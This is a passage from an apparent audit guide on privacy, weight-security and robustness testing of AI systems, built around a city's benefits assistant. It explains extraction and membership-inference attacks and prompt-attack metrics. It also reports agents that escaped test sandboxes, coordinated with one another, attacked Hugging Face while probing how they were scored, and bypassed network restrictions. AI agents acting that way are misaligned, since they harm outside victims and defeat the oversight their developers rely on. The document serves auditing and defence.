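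| User and context data | Conversations, and files the assistant looks up | Whether one resident can get another's details | Who can read stored conversations, and for how long |
| Model weights | The developer's copy of the model | Whether hired testers can copy a decoy file | Who can reach the real file, and what would reveal a copy |
| Connected systems | The benefits database and email | Whether testers can read or change them through the assistant | What the assistant has permission to do |

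A tester can measure leak rates for the first two assets by questioning a model thousands of times and counting the leaks. Evidence about how well the weights are protected comes mostly from reviews of security controls.

### Planted secrets and exposure

A model can memorise text that doesn't help it perform its task. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest of the number.

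They turned this into a measurement by planting secrets on purpose. They called these secrets canaries, the word that Do Rosario and colleagues later used for questions that a set of documents does not answer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Draw the digits at random and insert the sentence into the training data, once or many times.
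3. Train the model exactly as for the real product.
4. Work out how probable the model finds the sentence with each possible number, and rank the planted number among them.

Exposure is log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret). A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or 29.9. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 19.9. Each extra point halves the number of candidates an attacker would have to try. A model that had learned nothing about the secret would typically give an exposure of about 1. In one experiment, the planted number 281265017 ranked first, and the model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

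Exposure values are comparable only when the number of candidates is the same. The researchers also planted phrases of eight random words from a vocabulary of 267,735, for which the maximum exposure is 144. An exposure of 30 means complete memorisation of a nine-digit number, but the researchers could not extract a random-word phrase that reached an exposure of 60 in one model. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses the measure, also warns against comparing values when the number of candidates differs. An auditor should therefore report the number of candidates beside every exposure value.

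Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so testers often rank the secret against a random sample. If the secret ranks above all 10,000 numbers in a sample, they know only that its exposure is probably about 13 or more. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher values by fitting a curve to the sample, which can give a result above the true maximum.

They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. They inserted canaries between one and 10,000 times among about a billion sequences from users' emails. The model showed no sign of having memorized the rarest canaries. Even after 10,000 insertions, exposure reached only 10, which means that about one candidate in 1,000 ranked as high. The result is reassuring for a 2018 model trained on that much data, but it doesn't carry over to a small model that a supplier tunes repeatedly on a few thousand letters.

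Somebody has to plant the canaries before training, so an auditor who arrives afterwards must persuade the supplier to train a test model or add canaries to the next update. The test also needs a control group, since a model may complete some canaries by guessing. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) leaves a second set of canaries out of the training data and counts how many more of the planted ones the model completes.

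A supplier can use exposure to choose a safer training method. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy. After nine insertions of a canary, one model had memorised it well enough for extraction, while the other had memorised much less. Stopping training early did not prevent memorisation.

### How many attempts extraction takes

The city cannot infer from a high rank how likely a user is to see the secret, so testers measure this with extraction. They give the model the beginning of a text from its training data, often 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. When developers release a model, they often publish the share of texts it completes this way.

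Most published rates come from a single attempt in which the model always picks the most probable next token. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this misses leaks. For one text, the open model Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of the continuation and then went wrong because the correct token ranked second in probability. The text therefore counts as safe under the standard test. But most products choose tokens partly at random, and with that setting the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation.

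The number of attempts therefore belongs in the result. If a model produces the text with probability *q* on each query, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To reach a probability *p* of success, an attacker needs

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If each query has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 queries and a 90% chance in 230. An amateur could send that many in a weekend. If the chance per query is one in a million, a 90% chance takes about 2.3 million queries, which only a well-equipped attacker could send before someone noticed.

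Testers can calculate *q* without sending all those queries by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 95%, the whole passage has a probability of about 8%. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the two methods gave consistent results. The shortcut requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial products hide. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in a passage over several steps.

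Hayes and colleagues set no acceptable values for *n* and *p*, because a stock phrase and a card number deserve different treatment. An attacker can also check a card number elsewhere, so one success in several hundred attempts may be enough. For the city, *n* should be the number of queries an attacker could make before the supplier's limits stopped them. A limit of 100 queries a day per account delays the 230th query until the third day, but an attacker with three accounts can send all 230 in one day.

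The test assumes that the attacker already knows how the text begins. This is realistic for official letters, because a resident who has received one knows how everybody else's starts. It would be less realistic for private diaries.

### Membership inference

A membership inference test checks only whether a particular record was in the training data. The result can itself be sensitive. If the supplier tuned the model on letters to tenants in arrears, anyone who learns that Mrs Khan's letter was among them also learns that she was in arrears.

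The tester takes some records that were in the training data (members) and some that were not, and computes a score for each, such as the probability the model assigns to it. The test labels every record that scores above a threshold as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members.

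Membership inference attacks guess whether a record was in a model's training data, and many researchers used to report the overall share of correct guesses. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses two imaginary attacks to show why that is misleading. The first is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first reliably exposes anyone. A real attack on an image classifier had a similar problem. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only about 48% of the time on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be in the training data.

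They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their own attack, LiRA, trains many similar models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the audited model more closely resembles. It found ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack of its kind under these conditions.

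Suppose a test of the city's model has a true-positive rate of 5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it correctly flags 50 members and wrongly flags one non-member, so about 98% of the people it flags are members. In a city of 100,000 people with the same 1,000 members, it would flag the same 50 members and about 99 non-members, so only about a third would be members. The rates describe the model's leakage, but the damage also depends on how rare members are.

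### From an attack to a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

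Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Including or removing the record can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. In "pure" differential privacy, δ is zero.

This guarantee limits every possible membership test. If the "result" is that the test labels a record a member, the definition becomes

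true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

If δ = 0, the rates above give 0.05 ≤ e^ε × 0.001, so ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9. If the supplier had promised ε = 2, the test would have disproved the promise. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes how auditors can use this reasoning to catch software that does not provide its advertised guarantee.

The test can disprove a small ε but cannot prove one, because a better attack might find more leakage. Privacy audits therefore report a lower bound, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains. The bound also has to allow for chance. Suppose the 0.1% false-positive rate came from one error among 1,000 non-members and the 5% true-positive rate from 50 hits among 1,000 members. With 95% confidence limits on each rate, the true-positive rate could be as low as 3.9% and the false-positive rate as high as 0.47%, which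 lowers the bound from 3.9 to about 2.1. With the same rates in groups of 100,000, the bound would be about 3.7. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) includes such limits in its formula.

The supplier should also say what counts as one record. If Mrs Khan's arrears appear in 40 letters, a guarantee that covers one letter at a time protects her far less than one that covers everything about her. In an article on its guidelines for judging differential privacy claims, NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify people in a database. An auditor should ask such a vendor for ε, δ and the unit of protection.

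### What the tests find in large models

Researchers disagree about whether membership tests, which try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, work on large language models. Some studies reported success, with an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But those studies took their non-members from texts written after the model's training ended, so the tests could have succeeded by recognising newer texts instead of detecting membership. In fairer comparisons, most tests barely beat guessing.

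One possible explanation was that the attacks were too weak, since LiRA requires training many similar models, which is expensive when the models are large. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over a very large dataset. Its AUC on the largest model was 0.553.

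This is the best evidence on the dispute, and it suggests that the weakness is partly in the task itself, though the models were small by current standards. A low AUC also doesn't rule out a privacy leak, because the example attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty has an AUC of about 0.51. Before concluding that a model is safe, an auditor should check the few records for which the test's confidence is highest.

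Tuning a finished model also differs from the usual way of training a large one from scratch. When the researchers trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts that a model saw late in training also tended to be easier to identify. A supplier that makes several passes over a few thousand letters at the very end of training therefore probably faces a higher risk than one that trains a large model from scratch in the usual way.

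Membership can be hard to define for web text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may largely repeat one inside it, while a reworded text may contain the same private facts without matching the original. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025), some researchers now combine the weak signals from many texts to test whether a whole dataset was used. This method might show the city that a developer had trained on its archive, but not which residents were at risk.

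Extraction gives firmer evidence, because the recovered text can be compared with the original. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, although most models they tested had memorised little of most books. An average over all training texts would hide such a case. Famous books appear on the web many times, unlike a letter to one tenant, so the finding is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised such a letter. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues found that single-attempt tests miss more memorised text in larger models and for texts that occur more often.

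Google trained an open model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that tests found no exact or approximate memorisation, though the model is less useful than those trained without differential privacy.

An auditor needs both extraction and membership tests, because a model that passes one may still fail the other. In their membership study, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how easily they could tell that it was in the training data.

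### Data from conversations and files

A model that doesn't reveal private information from its training data may still reveal information from the current conversation. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested the two separately. For training data, they gave models up to 200 tokens of the text before an address in the Enron emails and checked whether the models produced the address. For conversations, they put names, phone numbers and social security numbers into the prompt and then asked for them. They repeated the second test after showing the model examples of refusals, and again after showing it examples of disclosure.

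Compressing the models to make them cheaper to run left training data about as private as before but weakened the protection of details from the conversation. A single privacy score could have concealed the change. A supplier that switches to a compressed version of the same model should therefore expect the auditor to repeat the conversation test.

Their leakage rate for training data averages the rates for the full email address, the part before the @ sign and the part after it. If a model recovered the full address in 2% of cases, the first part in 4% and the company's domain in 90%, the leakage rate would be 32%, even though anyone who knew the employer could guess the domain. The city should ask for the rate for full addresses.

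The conversation test also doesn't measure the city's main worry, which is that one resident will get another's details. To test this, the auditor can create 100 fictitious residents, each with a different amount of arrears, then sign in as one of them and ask for the others' amounts. Any reply containing one of those amounts is clearly a leak. If 1,000 attempts produce no leaks, the upper 95% confidence limit on the leak rate for similar attempts is still about 0.3%. An attacker may also try methods the auditor did not, such as hiding instructions in an uploaded document.

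For this asset, a review of controls can give better evidence than any number of questions. If the assistant can open every resident's file and is only instructed to show people their own, the protection depends on the model following that instruction. If the database releases only the file of the resident who has signed in, the model cannot reveal anyone else's, however the request is worded, and the auditor can concentrate on the database and the sign-in system. Similarly, an assistant without permission to change payments in a connected system cannot change them, whatever a user asks. Mökander and colleagues noted in 2023 that some risks to users' information can be audited only in the finished application, and risks that depend on these permissions are an example.

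### Why resistance to weight theft has no percentage

The percentage of attacks blocked doesn't show how well a company protects its model weights. A company could block 99.9999% of a million break-in attempts in a day and still lose its weights to one employee with a hard drive. A meaningful percentage requires a sample of comparable attempts, and attacks on weights are not comparable. Attackers choose their methods after studying the defences, the most dangerous ones attack rarely, and a successful theft may never be discovered. A single theft is also enough to let the thief run the model without the developer's safeguards.

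The usual alternative is to name the attacker that the defences should withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels this way.

| Level | Attacker to withstand | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
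| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The steps between the RAND levels, like those between the IEEE transparency levels, need not be equal, so "three out of five" does not mean 60% secure. These levels rate the defences, unlike assurance levels, which rate the auditor's confidence.

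RAND lists protective measures for each level, such as limiting who can access the weights and reducing the number of copies. Auditors can check these measures, but the level is a prediction about whether an attack would succeed. A company might have every measure on the list and still have its weights stolen by a method the list doesn't cover. The uncertainty is greatest at the highest level, because no auditor can stage an attack with 1,000 people and $1 billion.

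An auditor can measure some parts of the defence, such as how many people can copy the weights, how long the company takes to cancel a departing employee's access, and how much data can leave the network unnoticed. If the weights fill one terabyte and an alarm sounds whenever more than 10 gigabytes leave in a day, a thief needs 100 days to take them without triggering it. These figures show how well particular controls work, but auditors should not combine them into a score for the whole defence.

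### Control reviews and penetration tests

Many companies already have outside reviews of their general security. To be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a company has to assess its risks, decide which controls it needs and justify leaving out any of the 93 in the standard's annex. A certification body then checks this work, usually returning every year. Accounting firms write SOC 2 reports, using criteria set by the American accountants' association. A Type 1 report covers whether controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over several months. For example, they might pick 25 of the 300 employees who left during that time and check when each one lost access.

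A Type 2 report is useful evidence that staff follow the rules, but the auditor has to check its scope, because a report on the chat product may leave out the research computers where the weights are stored. Neither scheme was designed around the theft of model weights, and neither specifies what kind of attacker the company must withstand, so a company could hold both documents and be at SL2 or SL3.

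In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break into its systems. Brundage and colleagues value these tests because the testers look for failures that aren't on any checklist and combine several small weaknesses into a serious one. A successful break-in proves that a route exists, but a failed attempt shows only that these testers could not get in with the time, skills and starting access they had. A report of a failed attempt is therefore of little use without those details. For example, if two people spend five days trying to break in from the public internet and fail, that supports a claim about SL1 or SL2 at most.

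Each kind of evidence can correct the others. Suppose the supplier's policy allows four employees to read residents' conversations, but the auditor examines the system's settings and finds 11 accounts with access. The policy is sound, but staff have not followed it. Testers who start with an ordinary employee's laptop then copy a decoy file of conversations on the third day, and nobody notices for a week. The test shows that this lapse could expose residents' conversations.

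### What developers claim and outsiders have checked

Developers' public claims became more specific in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said it had more than 100 security controls in place to protect the model's weights, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the company's network. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well the company should protect models of different capabilities. Auditors should distinguish between recommending a level and claiming to have reached it, which is a stronger statement.

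Brundage and colleagues examined four risk categories and found that only information security was fully covered in company policies, in the California and New York laws on advanced AI, and in the EU's code of practice. But they also found that, as of December 2025, most outside assessors had only an ordinary user's access and concentrated on what models could do, and few examined the companies' controls. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach even their lowest assurance level, but that report covered the model's possible actions rather than the risk of someone stealing it.

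Leading developers also hold ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, so outsiders have checked some of their ordinary security controls. But no outside examination published by October 2026 appears to confirm that any of these developers meets a particular RAND security level. For now, customers should treat a developer's claims about resistance to weight theft as not independently verified.

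### The test environment

Developers test models for dangerous abilities in sandboxes, closed environments that are supposed to keep the models away from real systems. Several sandboxes failed in 2026. In July, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

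Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the training run.

None of these systems was publicly available in that setting, so an audit of the finished product would have missed all three. The victims were also outsiders, whereas most security reviews focus on what the company itself could lose. Auditors should therefore treat the places where a developer trains and tests models as connected systems, and check what those systems can reach and who would notice an escape.

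The auditor can test part of this with a harmless program instead of a dangerous model. The program tries to contact a computer that the auditor controls from inside the sandbox, and the auditor records whether it gets through and how long the alarm takes to go off. Detecting an escape quickly matters as much as preventing it. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

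The same questions apply to the auditor's equipment. If an auditor tests the city's assistant with real residents' files, or receives a developer's weights for closer study, the files or weights could also leak from the auditor. The auditor can use fictitious residents' files instead of real ones. To study the weights, the auditor can work on the developer's premises or accept the same controls and outside checks required of the developer.

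## Measuring robustness

Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when something changes, so a robustness score is hard to interpret unless the auditor states what changed. Mökander and colleagues connect robustness with the risks that a model may perform badly for people unlike those in its training data and that attackers may deliberately make it fail. Two other kinds of variation matter to users of the city's assistant. Residents phrase the same question in different ways, and the assistant may give different rulings even when the wording is identical.

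| Disturbance | What the auditor varies | What must stay the same | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or reformatting | Phrasing, layout, order of options | The meaning and the correct answer | The drop from the original wording, and the result for the worst wording |
| Data unlike the training data | Language, topic, date or group of users | The task, its difficulty and the marking | The drop from familiar data, and the result for the worst group |
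| Repetition of the same task | Nothing | The prompt, version and settings | The average, and the share of tasks that succeed every time |
| Deliberate attack | Whatever the assumed attacker can change | The attacker's goals and resources, and the defences | The worst case found: the share of goals the attacker reaches |

The cause of the disturbance determines whether an average or a worst case is more useful. Residents don't choose their wording to make the assistant fail, so an average over many wordings describes the service they typically get. An attacker keeps looking until one input works, so an average over all attempts is a poor measure of the danger.

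### Bounded changes to images

Methods for measuring robustness are most settled in image classification, where a program gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often change the colours of a picture so slightly that people see no difference but the program gives the wrong label. Researchers can compare the robustness of different programs because they agree on a limit on the size of the change, a common set of attacks and a public ranking.

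*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. The most common limit lets an attacker change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8. Researchers chose this limit so that the correct label should stay the same, since a picture of a cat changed this little still shows a cat.

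Testers can't check every permitted change to a picture, so they run attacks and count the pictures on which all of them fail. This count is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack could only lower it. Weak attacks can therefore make a model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no adjustment for each model. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from published papers, all but one scored lower than their papers had reported, often by more than 10%.

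RobustBench is a public website that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the test themselves, flag results that may be unreliable and record a lower score if someone finds a stronger attack. In late 2020, the main ranking included an undefended classifier whose accuracy was 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0.00% under attack. The best defended model scored 65.87% under attack, while three others with published defences scored below 0.3%.

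*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 98 defended models in the same ranking. The best of them correctly labelled 75.28% of pictures under attack and 93.6% of unaltered pictures. The best undefended models score higher than 93.6% on unaltered pictures. None of the 98 was more recent than 2024, so the ranking method is settled, even though models still can't reliably withstand attacks.

The score also covers only a narrow property. Croce and colleagues themselves call resistance to small changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a comparison of 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that even simple software can detect AutoAttack's changes at the usual limit, so such attacks would seldom succeed in practice.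 AutoAttack is also too strong to distinguish between ordinary models: *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that it reduces nearly all undefended classifiers to less than 10% accuracy.

### Certified guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a model's label for an input stays the same for every change up to a certain size. Failed attacks don't prove this, because a stronger attack might succeed. Robust accuracy therefore lies between the lower bound given by certificates and the upper bound given by attacks.

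Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a method that works with any classifier:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each. The standard deviation of the noise is σ.
2. Have the classifier label every copy.
3. Use the most common label as the answer.
4. Estimate *p*, the probability of that label, and use it to calculate the size of change that cannot alter the answer.

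The added noise is much larger than the attacker's change and drowns it out. The certified size, called the radius, is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. It gives the point on the bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. The radius measures the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), on a scale where 1 is the full range of a colour value. A change of size 0.64 could alter one value by 163 steps out of 255, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each.

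This formula treats all the other labels as a single label. If the second most likely label has a probability of only 0.05, the full formula, R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(0.9) − Φ⁻¹(0.05)), gives a larger radius of 0.73.

More noise increases the radius for a given *p*, but it also makes the pictures harder to label. The researchers tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that random guessing would label correctly 0.1% of the time. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that get the correct label and a radius at least as large as the change.

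| Size of change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The steep fall follows from the formula. With σ at 0.5, a radius of 2.0 requires the same label on 99.997% of noisy copies.

A certificate guarantees that the label will not change, but the label may still be wrong. The guarantee covers the procedure with the added noise, so a supplier that sells the original classifier without the noise cannot claim it. Because *p* is estimated from a sample, the radius is limited even when every copy gets the same label. With 1,000 copies, the 95% lower limit on *p* is then about 0.997, which limits the radius to about 1.37 when σ is 0.5.

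### Why language has no such limit

The number of altered letters or words does not measure how much a question's meaning has changed. A question about housing benefit can be completely reworded without changing its meaning, but deleting "not" reverses it. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) reports that earlier studies relied on rules of thumb such as altering a character or replacing words with synonyms. Even a near-synonym can change the meaning. Replacing "partner" with "husband", for example, changes the question for an unmarried couple.

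Software can judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, but *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that the best tools for this are language models, the same kind of system that is being tested. The tool may therefore make the same error as the assistant, and nobody would notice.

Deliberate attacks are even harder to bound. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, explain that limiting how much an attacker can change an image makes sense because the correct label depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, the label "dog" is correct. A language model that gives dangerous instructions has failed however the attacker worded the request, so researchers usually set no limit on wording. A certificate then has no defined set of changes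 to cover. Testers also cannot rely on a standard attack suite, because people still find worse failures in language models than automated searches do.

### Rewording and reformatting

An auditor can still hold the meaning constant by having someone check each rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used one language model to reword 285 questions and two others to judge the results. It kept the 262 questions for which both judges agreed that the meaning and constraints were unchanged, the English was natural and the wording really differed. The researchers read 50 of the rewordings and found no changes of meaning. The four models they tested showed no statistically reliable shift in their answers. The city's auditor could use the same procedure with two benefits officers as judges, because a language model might miss the difference between a partner and a husband.

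Other studies found that prompt wording had large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises several of them. In one, which covered 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test cases, different wordings changed the ranking of the models. In another, Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and 54.86% with its best.

That model is from 2023, but newer models can be sensitive to prompt wording too. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the novelty of what models write, compared its original prompt with five rewordings. Mistral Large 4 had a mean score of 5.16 with the original and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the rewordings. Its average shift was the largest of any model in the comparison. A report based only on the original prompt would have understated the model's usual score.

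Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how its answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that changed the instructions and layout but not the questions. One common automatic scoring method counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model instead judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable across templates, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

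Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their evidence about average scores is strong, but their check by human markers, which covered 50 questions from each benchmark, shows that individual answers still changed. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 was either right with all 12 prompt templates or wrong with all 12 for 86% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, this was true of only 52%. Gemma-2 was probably guessing at many of the harder questions, and when a model guesses, changing the template can change which questions it gets right without changing its average score.

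Each resident gets a single answer, so the auditor should report several figures from the same test rather than only an average. Suppose the city's assistant gives the right ruling on 90% of questions in their original wording, on 87% averaged over five sets of rewordings and on 79% for the worst set. The average drop is 3 percentage points and the worst is 11, but for 26% of the questions at least one rewording changes the ruling. The report should also give the number of rewordings, because adding more can lower the worst result but cannot raise it.

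### Data unlike the training data

RobustBench has a separate ranking for common image corruptions, which imitate changes that can occur naturally. The score is the average accuracy over all types and severities of corruption, since no attacker is choosing the worst one.

It is hard to show that test data differ from a language model's training data, because developers train these models on much of the web and rarely publish exactly what they used. Rando and colleagues argue that test sets truly separate from the training data hardly exist any longer. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), building models that behave appropriately and predictably outside their training data is an unsolved problem.

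An auditor can choose questions of a kind that is probably rare or absent in the model's training data, such as questions about rules that changed after training, questions about households with unusual living arrangements, or questions in a less common language. The auditor needs to pair each one with a more typical question that benefits officers consider equally difficult. Otherwise, accuracy might drop only because the new questions are harder.

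An average can hide poor results for a small group. If the assistant is right 92% of the time for residents who ask 95% of the questions, and 60% of the time for residents who ask the other 5%, its overall accuracy is still 90.4%. Mökander and colleagues mention group robustness, which compares performance across parts of the population, as one of several measures of robustness, and recommend using more than one. The 60% matters more to the city than the 90.4%, especially if those residents cannot easily get help elsewhere.

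### Repeating the same task

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its random choice of words is turned off, because small differences in how servers do the arithmetic can change the result.

Repetition matters most for agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Suppose the city's assistant can update residents' records and succeeds in 90% of runs. If the runs are independent, it has a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Researchers call the share of tasks that succeed in all *k* runs pass^k. It differs from pass@k, the share that succeed in at least one of *k* runs, which would be almost 100% here. A resident with one application needs to know how often the agent succeeds, but a supplier that advertises pass@8 is reporting the agent's best result in eight runs.

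The 43% figure is correct only if every task has the same 90% chance of success. If 90 tasks in 100 always succeed and the other 10 always fail, the average is still 90%, but the share that succeed eight times in a row is also 90%. With an average of 90%, that share can therefore be anywhere from 43% to 90%, and the auditor has to repeat each task to measure it. If the failures are limited to ten known kinds of task, the city could send those to its staff, but it can't do that if any task might fail.

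Repetition also serves as a control for the rewording test. In the auditor's first test, 52 of the 200 questions failed because their six wordings did not all produce the same ruling. If the auditor asks each original question six times and 20 questions still produce conflicting rulings, the wording probably accounts for only about 32 of the 52 failures.

### Reliability of agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured several disturbances together. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks such as finding information on the web and working with files. They also used 26 of the 50 original airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and left out the other 24 because other researchers had found errors in them.

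The models attempted each task five times without changes and again with five rewordings of the instructions. In separate tests, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed the names and formats that the tools used. They did not test deliberate attacks.

The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The score for each of the other disturbances is accuracy under the disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when the instructions change therefore scores 0.9 for prompt robustness.

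Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures and format changes well but differed widely in how they handled reworded instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and do not always use the same one.

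These scores need to appear beside accuracy. An agent that fails every task on every run gets a perfect 1 for consistency, and an agent that gets 20% of tasks right with or without rewording gets a perfect 1 for prompt robustness. Consistency scores from five runs are also somewhat too high on average. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2.

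Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, and that they connected the models to tools in only one way per benchmark. The results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates, but weaker evidence about how reliable a particular product will be. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most failures by agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so the city should count failures and record what each one did.

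### What an attack success rate depends on

Testers usually summarise deliberate attacks on language models with an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that, despite the name, published rates usually give the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A tester might have 100 goals, each a forbidden request, and count a goal as reached if any of several attempts succeeds. The rate then depends on the choice of goals, the number of attempts, the attacker's effort and the judge that decides what counts as success.

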